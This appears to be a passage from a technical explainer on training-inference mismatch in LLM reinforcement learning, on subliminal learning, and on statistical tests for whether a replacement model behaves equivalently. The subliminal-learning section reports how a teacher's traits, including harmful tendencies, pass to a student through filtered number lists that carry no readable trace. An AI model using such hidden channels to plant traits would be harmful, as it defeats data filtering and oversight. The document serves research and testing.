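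The inference engine is the component here, and the training loop is the surrounding system. The two engines were close on average but not on every token, and one led to a collapse that the other avoided. This shows that a small average difference can be harmful. The result is consistent with the bound nε, because the engine had written at least 140,000 answers by step 280, many of them probably thousands of tokens long. With that many calls, the bound is useful only if ε is well below one in 140,000 per answer.

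Many training methods take several update steps on each batch of answers. They divide each token's current probability by its probability when the answer was generated, and clip this ratio to limit how far each update goes. The software can get the old probability from either the inference engine or the training engine, and *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* finds that both choices fail.

If the training engine recomputes the old probability, the ratio is computed against a distribution that didn't generate the tokens. In a run with the smaller model, the training score fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, then dropped to almost zero after step 1,665. During the first decline, the usual warning sign, the divergence between the current and old distributions, stayed close to its level in the healthy run.

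If the inference engine passes on its own probability, the ratio is correct, but the update still optimizes the model as the training engine runs it, rather than as the inference engine runs it. In the first ten steps of a separate run on school mathematics, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction from the one their advantage indicated, compared with none under VeXact. On the same training problems as in the run that fell to almost zero, the training score fell to about 0.4 with the inference engine's probability and stayed at around 0.93 with VeXact. Runs with other random seeds and with a Llama model showed the same pattern.

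### Remedies for the mismatch

VeXact removes the cause by using the training engine's kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics processor. It makes them add numbers in a fixed order, regardless of how many requests the processor handles at once. This makes it slower, because faster kernels change their order of work to suit the load.

Importance weighting corrects the update without changing the engines, by multiplying each token's contribution by p/q. In the example above, "yes" gets the weight 0.5/0.6 and "no" gets 0.5/0.4, and the pushes cancel again. But a token with a tiny q can receive an enormous weight and dominate the update. Weighting whole answers makes this worse, because the token ratios multiply. Li, Zhou and Lan measured a total gap of 8.9 nats on long answers with the 8-bit engine, a factor of about 7,000.

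Developers therefore cap the weights or drop tokens whose weight falls outside a fixed range. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a fixed cap treats tokens unequally. They compare the odds that the two engines give a token. If the training engine's odds are e^ε times the inference engine's, then

p/q = p + (1 − p)e^ε.

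Suppose the engines' odds for a token differ by a factor of 5. A token with p = 0.1 then has a weight of 4.6, and one with p = 0.99 has a weight of 1.04. A cap of 2 reduces the first weight but not the second, although the odds differ by the same factor for both tokens. Yu, Zhao and colleagues instead cap the factor e^ε, which is equivalent to capping the weight at 1 + λ(1 − p). With their λ of 2.3, the caps for the two tokens are 3.07 and 1.023, so both weights are reduced.

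They compared the remedies by training three mixture-of-experts models on school mathematics. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests, in percent.

| Remedy | Qwen 1.5 MoE | DeepSeek V2 Lite | Qwen 3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| FP16 number format | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| Exact weights p/q | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
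| Weights capped at 2 | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Dropping tokens outside a fixed range | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Cap on the odds | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

Yu, Zhao and colleagues' method comes first in every column, but it beats dropping tokens by less than one point, and results vary by up to a few points between random seeds. None of the uncorrected runs collapsed, so the table shows which remedy helps a model learn more but can't show which one prevents a collapse. Caps can also do harm. Lowering the fixed cap from 2 to 1.13 cut the first model's average to 8.9%, far below where it had started.

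The number format is easier to change. FP16 and the more common BF16 both use 16 bits, but FP16 uses three more of them for precision, so it rounds more finely within its narrower range. Earlier work had reported that this stabilises training. In the table it makes almost no difference, and *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that runs collapsed with FP16 much as they had with BF16.

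Zhang and colleagues also tried several kinds of importance weighting on a model with 4 billion parameters. Most delayed the collapse but then made it worse. Only capping the weights of single tokens prevented it. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch*, the best correction capped the weights of single tokens and also rejected whole answers on which the engines disagreed too much in total. It followed the VeXact run closely, though the paper notes that choosing the thresholds is largely guesswork without such a run to compare with.

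Zhang and colleagues propose preventing the collapse by lowering the learning rate during training. They noticed that the average answer suddenly became three to four times as long early in training, well before the collapse. Their schedule keeps the learning rate constant until about 1.8 times the step where this jump occurs, then halves it at regular intervals down to a tenth of its initial value. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the jump came near step 110 and the first halving at step 204, and training stayed stable. When they delayed the first halving until step 250, training still collapsed.

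### Numerics or optimisation?

The two sides disagree about what causes the collapse. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* concludes that numerical differences alone can cause it, because training stays stable once they are removed. Zhang and colleagues argue that the optimisation produces the mismatch. In their runs, the mismatch grew with the size of the gradients, and a learning rate ten times lower kept it down. They suspect that large, noisy updates move the weights into regions where small rounding errors have large effects.

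They support this with two calculations. For small learning rates, halving the rate roughly halves the progress per step but cuts the damage from noise to a quarter. The error that the mismatch causes in the gradient is at most C·T² for answers of T tokens, where C depends on the gap between the engines per token. Tripling the length of answers therefore makes this limit nine times as high, even if the gap per token stays the same.

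The two sets of experiments are compatible. If a collapse requires both a numerical gap and large updates, removing either one prevents it, so neither set can show that the factor it removed was the main cause. In that case, a team that can't match its kernels can still prevent a collapse by lowering its learning rate.

Li, Zhou and Lan offer a way to separate the two. Many systems save time by letting the inference engine go on writing with old weights while training continues. The total gap for a token is then the sum of two parts:

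log p(new weights) − log q = [log p(new weights) − log p(old weights)] + [log p(old weights) − log q].

The first bracket is the policy lag, which exists only because the weights have changed. The second is the numerical discrepancy between the engines, which stayed at about 0.02 nats in the reported runs while the lag grew a hundredfold. The lag also distorts the next update, which in turn changes the next lag.

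A correction that works for one part can fail for the other. The table shows a 0.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on number puzzles after 40 steps. Centring subtracts the average push that the inference engine's distribution would produce, which is 0.1 in the "yes" and "no" example.

| Correction | 8-bit engine | Engine with old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Capped importance weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
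| Centring | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Training without either kind of mismatch gave 46.5%. Centring is enough to counter a constant numerical bias, but not a growing lag. Importance weights also fail once the lag is large, because a few tokens then have most of the total weight. Li, Zhou and Lan recommend copying the updated model weights to the inference engine as soon as the weighted batch's effective sample size falls below half its token count.

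This split only partly settles the dispute. Zhang and colleagues copied the weights after every update, so their runs had no such lag, but the mismatch still grew. Li, Zhou and Lan stopped after 40 steps, whereas the sharp rise in the other runs began around step 300, so the numerical part may not stay constant for that long. Zhang and colleagues' measure also adds up the gaps over a whole answer, so longer answers raise it. Answer length can't fully explain the rise, though, because the answers lengthened around step 100 and the mismatch rose sharply only around step 300.

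### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Developers often train one model, the student, on text from another, the teacher, and they may filter the text first. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) showed that the student can still learn things from the text that developers can't find in it.

Researchers instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter removed every reply that contained anything except numbers in the required format. The researchers then trained a student model, GPT-4.1 nano, on the remaining replies, without the instruction about owls. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The same method passed on harmful tendencies from a teacher that had acquired them through earlier training.

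Several controls rule out simpler explanations. Students that trained on lists from the same model without the owl instruction showed no such increase, so training on numbers alone doesn't cause it. Putting the owl teacher's lists into a model's prompt also had no effect, which suggests that the lists contain no message that a model can read. The trait generally didn't pass between different base models, except between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same initial weights.

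Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why the base model matters. Let the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small vector d, and let J be the matrix of slopes that says how each output on the training prompts changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. One small step of training the student to match them, with learning rate η and half the squared difference as the error, changes its weights by ηJᵀJd. The part of this change that points along d is proportional to

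d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²,

which is never negative. Whatever the prompts are about, the student doesn't move away from the teacher, and it usually moves towards it. If the student has a different base, d no longer describes the difference between the two, and the argument fails.

A model with three weights, w, u and v, shows why a student's starting weights matter. Its output is wu on number prompts and wv on animal prompts, and all three weights start at 1. Raising w to 1.2 gives the teacher its trait and raises both outputs to 1.2. A student with the same starting weights then trains only on the teacher's number output, in very small steps. Its w and u rise equally, to about 1.095, so its animal output also rises to about 1.095, nearly half of the teacher's increase. A second student starts with w = 10 and u = v = 0.1, which gives the same initial outputs. It learns the number task almost entirely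 by changing u, so its animal output rises by only 0.00002. Two students with identical outputs before training can therefore have different outputs after training on the same data.

#### How alike the data were

The lists from teachers with and without the trait were at most equal in meaning, in that a reader would find only numbers in both. They can't have had the same distribution, because students trained on them would then have shown the trait equally often. The difference can still be tiny for any single list. With 10,000 lists, a distance of 0.0001 per list is enough for the bound nε to allow students that differ completely. Schrodi and colleagues later found the difference at a small number of positions, where the teacher with the trait chooses a different digit than a teacher without it would. When they excluded these positions from training, the effect disappeared.

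Subliminal learning therefore shows that having the same meaning isn't enough to make two sets of text interchangeable as training data. They can mean the same thing to any reader and still produce different models, and filtering the text by meaning can't prevent this.

#### Does the effect depend on the fine-tuning method?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to a common shortcut in fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a model's large weight matrices W₀ unchanged and adds a product of two thin matrices to each:

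W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

α sets the strength of the change. The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, a rank of 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models at many LoRA ranks. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks, 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, owls and wolves. It never appeared for dolphins, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights without LoRA. They suggest that a student can match the teacher's digits either by learning the digits themselves or by adopting the preference that produced them, and that some ranks make the second more likely.

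The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In the main experiments, this was a sentence telling the model that it is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. The table shows how often students of a wolf-loving teacher named the wolf, at the rank where they did so most often. Before fine-tuning, they named it 8.9% of the time.

| System prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with no system prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
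|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 13.1% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.6% | 19.9% | 19.1% |
| ChatGPT | 1.0% | 13.3% | 97.9% |

Nief and colleagues also switched the LoRA change on at single words. Applying it only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt restored most of the effect, while applying it everywhere else restored very little. When there was no system prompt, the effect came from the markers that separate the turns of a conversation.

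These results show that subliminal learning is fragile in the open models that Nief and colleagues tested, but they don't establish the broader claim in the paper's title. Cloud and colleagues found the strongest and most consistent effects in OpenAI's models, which they fine-tuned through a service whose method OpenAI doesn't disclose. They also found the effect in a small image classifier trained without LoRA. Their theorem doesn't involve LoRA either, though it covers only the direction of a small step, not the size of the effect.

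This fragility shouldn't much reassure a company that trains on another model's text, because commercial fine-tuning services often use LoRA and the trait is easy to miss when it depends on the prompt. Someone who tested the student in the last row only as Qwen would have seen it name the wolf in at most 1% of its replies.

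## Testing a replacement for a particular system

The company with the e-mail software only needs the new version to work in one program, on the e-mails its customers send, and it can decide in advance how much change in the results it will accept. Whether the new version meets that standard is a much easier question than contextual equivalence, which requires the two versions to be interchangeable in every surrounding system.

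Let C be the class of systems that the company cares about, and let m be the largest change it will tolerate. The company also lists the outcomes that matter, such as "the software promises a refund without looking up the order". The claim to test is that, for every system E in C and every outcome A on the list,

|Pr(A occurs in E[old]) − Pr(A occurs in E[new])| ≤ m.

A test supports this claim only for the systems it covers, so the company has to write down which systems the claim is about. If its developers reword the instructions every month, the test must include several wordings. The same applies to the host that runs the model, the sampling settings, the parser, the longest run the software allows and the number of agents that switch models together. If the company also fine-tunes the model, it has to fine-tune the new version in the same way and test the result.

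### Recording the prompts

The company can first record the prompts that its software actually sends, including the second prompt with the customer's order. It can then send each recorded prompt to both versions several times and compare the answers. Finally, it can run the whole software many times with each version and compare how often each outcome occurs. It needs many runs because even two runs of the same version can end differently.

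Ordinary logs often omit details needed to replay an agent's requests. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) compares several formats for recording agents and finds that no existing format among them keeps enough structured content to resend the same requests word for word. The paper's own format stores the complete messages, tool definitions, request settings and times of every call. The paper's public collection has 10,056 agent sessions with 241,674 calls, or about 24 per session.

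The company should query both versions during the same period, because hosts change their models and software. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agents, treats rerunning a prompt a month later as a new experiment. The old version's stored answers are also a poor substitute for fresh ones, since a log usually contains just one answer per prompt. The company should therefore collect as many answers as it expects to need from the old version before the vendor retires it.

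### Testing whether two models are equal

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced a test for customers who suspect that a host has altered a model. The test compares the host's answers with answers from the published weights, and the same method works for comparing an old version with a new one.

1. Sample the same number of answers from each model, using the same set of prompts.
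2. Measure the similarity of any two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token.
3. Calculate D, which is the average similarity within the first sample, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between the two.
4. Shuffle the answers between the samples at random and calculate D again. Repeat this many times.
5. Reject equality if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D at least as large as the original one.

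Suppose two versions answer "yes" with probabilities 0.70 and 0.65, and otherwise answer "no". Two answers from the first version match with probability 0.58, two from the second match with probability 0.545, and one from each match with probability 0.56. The expected D is 0.58 + 0.545 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.005, whereas for equal models it would be 0.

The measure of similarity determines which differences the test can find. Gao and colleagues point out that if the measure records only whether each answer passes an automatic check, the test compares the models' accuracy. The e-mail company could compare only the first word of each reply, and run a separate test on the text that goes into the second prompt.

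A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the median power was 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of five models. (A watermark is a hidden pattern that lets a host recognise its own text.) Power was much lower against models that differed only in using 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. The test always distinguished different models, except within the Llama family, where its power was 76% for Llama 3 8B and its successor, Llama 3.1 8B.

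Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024, and flagged 11 of them. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the hosts that passed every test.) A large D doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. Across pairs of services, D explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap on programming tasks.

#### When only some answers differ

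A host might use a cheaper model for only a share ρ of requests. The expected D is then ρ² times its value under full substitution, so at 10% substitution it is only 1% as large. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed answers from large Llama models with answers from their 8-bit versions. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the test flagged a difference about 5% of the time, which is no better than its false-alarm rate.

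A company has a similar problem if its new version differs on only a few kinds of e-mail, but the signal is less diluted because D is an average over prompts. If the versions differ on a tenth of the prompts, D falls to a tenth rather than a hundredth.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compare one answer from the host with 100 answers from a local copy of the model, for each of 100 prompts. They score each answer by averaging the logarithms of its tokens' ranks in the local model's list of likely next tokens. For each prompt, they calculate the share of local answers that score lower than the host's answer, breaking ties at random. If the host runs the same model, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so clustering among the 100 shares indicates a different model.

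Zhu and colleagues averaged the power of their own test and of the test by Gao and colleagues over all levels of substitution from 0 to 100%. Against 4-bit versions of three models, Zhu's test had an average power between 0.39 and 0.64, and Gao's between 0.21 and 0.63. Against 8-bit versions of two of these models, neither test had an average power above 0.09.

One host left out the space at the start of each answer, and the test by Gao and colleagues flagged it in every trial. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the test flagged the host in only 21% of trials. Zhu and colleagues consider it an advantage that their own test largely ignores such details. But a missing space may be the only difference that matters for a program that compares the first characters of a reply with a fixed word.

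#### Allowing for legitimate differences

Honest hosts often run the right model with their own temperature, penalties for repeated words or system prompt. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to separate such choices from substitution. They measure how surprising each answer is to the claimed model (minus the logarithm of its probability) and calculate

z = (surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation.

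They choose the temperature that brings the sum of all the answers' z values closest to zero, which absorbs changes that affect every answer. Then they count the answers with a z above 3, which the claimed model would rarely write. To set a threshold for this count, they run the model themselves in 16 to 19 acceptable configurations and choose a number that each configuration exceeds at most 5% of the time.

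In tests of 26 services that ran the right model with ordinary settings, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The table shows the test's power against some of the substitutes with 200 requests.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Answers | 5% substituted | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | short | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B | short | 0.29 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
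| Qwen 3.8 27B | Qwen 3.6 27B, outside host | short | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Qwen 3.6 27B, outside host | long | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Qwen 3.6 27B, developer's platform | long | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Mei and colleagues also set the two earlier tests' thresholds to allow for the same configurations, and neither test then detected 10% substitution. But their own test almost never detected the earlier Qwen release in the last row, although it usually detected the same release from another host. It also flagged one service, which adds its own system prompt, in 79% of tests with short answers and 99% with long ones, though nothing suggested that the service used another model.

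A company replacing a model needs its own list of acceptable differences, which may not match one made to catch dishonest hosts. The two later tests also require one model's weights, so only the test by Gao and colleagues can compare two versions of a closed model.

### Identifying a model from one-word answers

In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked 94 models everyday questions such as "Name a smell" and recorded how often each model gave each answer. Many models give the same answer, but a model that says "petrichor" where most say "lavender" tends to say it again. Parikh attributes a new set of answers to the model most likely to produce them.

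With one answer to each of 40 questions, this method identified the right model 92.5% of the time, compared with about 1% by guessing. With 96 questions it was right 98.4% of the time, and every remaining error was between models of the same family. No number of questions could tell apart two models with exactly the same distributions, so distinct models are rarely exactly equal, even on prompts of a few words. A program that asks 40 such questions can therefore behave differently with almost any two of them.

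Parikh also tested 96 services, and 92 answered most like the model they claimed to offer. One of the other four claimed to offer Llama 4 Maverick but answered like Gemma 4, gave its name as Gemma 4, and charged for the number of tokens Gemma 4 would use. The host maintained that it was serving Llama. Of the 92 that matched, 18 still differed detectably from other hosts of the same model.

Added system prompts can cause such differences. Parikh cites AgentProv, an audit of hosts, in which an added prompt made Gao and colleagues' test reject honest models 67% of the time and Zhu and colleagues' test 53% of the time.

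Two versions are hardly ever exactly equal, so the result of a test for exact equality depends mostly on how many answers the company checks. If it checks enough, it will find a difference, which may be harmless, but if it checks too few, it will miss even a serious one.

### Equivalence within a stated margin

Suppose the old version handles 45 of 50 test e-mails correctly and the new version handles 42 of another 50 correctly. The difference isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the versions perform equally well. The 90% confidence interval for the old version's advantage runs from about −5 to +17 percentage points, so the new version could be much worse.

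An equivalence test assumes that the versions differ by at least a margin m and requires evidence against that assumption. The usual procedure uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the new version is worse by m or more and the other to rule out that it is better by m or more. Both tests succeed only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −m and +m. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), which applies the procedure to translation scores, describes this as shifting the burden of proof. If the sample is too small, the result is inconclusive and can't be mistaken for evidence that the versions are equivalent.

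Testers should justify the margin and choose it before they see the results. The translation paper allows a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, which is about a fifth of a standard deviation and less than the usual disagreement between human graders. A company could instead base the margin on how many wrong refunds a day it can afford.

A difference can be statistically detectable and still lie within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compares how well 12 models solve puzzles in English and Korean, with a margin of 10 points. All 12 pass the equivalence test, although a more sensitive test detects differences of up to 4.8 points in four of them.

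*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses an equivalence test to compare models for a pipeline that turns written rules into workflows. On 635 rules, a set-up with GPT-5.3-chat was equivalent to GPT-5.2 within 5 points, but equivalent to Claude Opus 4.6 only within 7 points. The best set-up with GPT-4.1 would have needed a margin of 12 points to count as equivalent. Each model answered only once per rule, so the confidence intervals don't include variation between runs.

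#### How many test items a margin requires

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of test items when both versions answer the same ones:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · d / m².

Here d is the share of items that exactly one version gets right. For example, Singh compared two methods of compressing Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 mathematics questions. The average scores differed by only 0.58 points, but the model answered 9.1% of the questions correctly only with the first method and 8.5% only with the second. With d = 0.177, the formula gives 2,730 questions for a margin of 2 points and four times as many for a margin of 1 point.

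Even this is too few questions for the 80% chance of success that Singh intends. Both one-sided tests have to succeed, and with these constants both succeed only 60% of the time, even if the versions are equally accurate. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 corrects this and raises the number to about 3,800 questions. If the versions differ slightly in accuracy, the company needs even more.

Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none stated a margin in advance. In public test records, 145 comparisons showed exactly equal accuracy, but in 128 of them the two models got different questions right. An equivalence test on average scores can't reveal these differences. A company that cares about them has to set a separate limit on negative flips, which are questions the original model got right and the replacement gets wrong.

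### A system that makes 200 calls

Suppose the company's software makes 200 calls per run, and no outcome's probability may change by more than 0.1. By the bound nε, it is enough for the two versions to differ by at most 0.1/200 = 0.0005 on each call.

If the company could directly observe whether the versions give different answers, it could count mismatches. With a mismatch probability of 0.0005, the chance of seeing none in 6,000 independent trials is 0.9995⁶⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. So after 6,000 trials without a mismatch, the company could be 95% confident that the probability is below 0.0005. If one mismatch occurred, it would need about 9,500 trials in total to reach the same conclusion. It should draw each trial from a different recorded run and choose a call from that run at random, so that the trials are independent and represent the whole run.

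Mismatches are harder to interpret when answers are sampled. Two identical models that each say "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" otherwise will disagree 42% of the time if we sample them independently. The mismatch rate is never lower than the total variation distance between the two answer distributions, no matter how we pair the samples. A low rate therefore proves that the versions are close, but a high rate can come from sampling alone.

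Making both versions always choose the most likely token doesn't solve the problem for whole texts. Cai and colleagues did this with 100 prompts, and the answers from various hosts never exactly matched those from a local copy of the same model. Counting can still work for what the software extracts from a reply, such as the category word, if each version nearly always gives the same category for the same e-mail.

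Otherwise the company has to estimate probabilities, which takes far more data. To show that two versions' probabilities of outputting "yes" on one prompt are within 0.0005 of each other, when both are about 0.7, the company would need about 14 million outputs from each version.

Testing the outcome directly takes far fewer calls. For a single outcome and a margin of 0.1, about 430 full runs (86,000 calls) with each version are enough for an 80% chance of passing if the versions are equally good, whatever the outcome's probability. Fewer calls are enough because the runs test one outcome of one system, while an ε of 0.0005 would limit every outcome of every system that makes 200 calls. But a margin of 0.1 is much too wide for rare disasters. If none of 430 runs with the new version makes a wrong payment, the true rate could still be as high as 0.7%.

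### Replay or full runs

Replaying recorded prompts takes little compute, and each recorded call can be a separate test. Prompts recorded with the old version are also enough for testing the replacement if the two versions are very close on them, by the coupling argument for average distances.

Most updates change the text too much for a replay of recorded prompts to be a reliable test. In the kettle example, the new version's reply makes the software take a different path, so the software would never send it the recorded second prompt, which contains the order and the old version's first answer. The new version could still do well on that prompt in a replay. The replay also leaves out prompts that contain the new version's own earlier mistakes.

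Some tools are designed to avoid such new paths. *AgentReplay* (2026) repeats the recorded sequence of calls and doesn't let the agent choose its actions again. This suits its purpose of comparing the speed of serving systems on the same work, but it can't show what a new model would have done.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a test between a replay and a full run. The new model does its own reasoning but receives stored tool results from an earlier investigation instead of making live calls. The software then compares the two models' conclusions at each step and their final verdicts. The paper suggests running this test on 50 real investigations at a time.

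But a new model may make a tool call that the old one never made. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses recorded tool results, returns an error in this case and counts an entirely new route as a failure. A better model could therefore score worse for finding a better route. The benchmark uses recorded results despite this drawback because, with live tools, a model's score would depend on when the test took place.

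Full runs include the prompts that result from the new model's own outputs, but they cost more and need a safe test environment. The e-mail company would need a test copy of its order database and a way to intercept replies, so that no customer receives two answers. It should also alternate runs of the two versions, so that a change in a search tool affects both equally. Replays can first reject unsuitable versions at lower cost, and full runs can then test the versions that pass.

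### Testing at Airbnb

Airbnb uses several of these methods for its language-model systems, as Saberidokht explains in *From weeks to a day*. Its engineers had checked language detection, preprocessing, the model and the serving software separately, but the combined system still surprised them. For example, preprocessing could cut off a field that the model relied on.

They now run a small set of inputs through the entire production path before each release and measure both quality and the slowest response times. The set reflects normal traffic but includes extra cases from rare languages and unusual kinds of input, and cases from past incidents. Small corrections to a model also go through a canary release, which applies the change to a small share of traffic first and reverses it automatically if problems appear.

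Airbnb's engineers also had noisy measurements. About three quarters of the model-written reference answers changed when regenerated, and a judge's average score for the same data drifted by about 1%, while real improvements were often only 1–3%. The engineers now store the reference answers and the judge's scores and reuse them for identical inputs. This saves a lot of work, because more than half of the outputs from different candidate models were identical strings.

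Storing a score makes it repeatable but not more accurate. In Saberidokht's example, a judge scores the same answer anywhere from 0.45 to 0.88. The store keeps whichever score came first, so comparing that answer with a differently worded one depends partly on luck. A small set of inputs also provides little evidence about rare failures. Saberidokht mentions no equivalence margin.

A canary release can miss effects that appear only when the new version handles all the traffic. In the earlier example, the old version grants a refund for 49% of complaints and the new one for 51%. If the new version handles only 1% of the complaints, it adds about two refunds a day, which hardly affects how often the total exceeds the finance department's limit. The company would see the full effect only after switching completely, and it couldn't switch back once the vendor had retired the old version.
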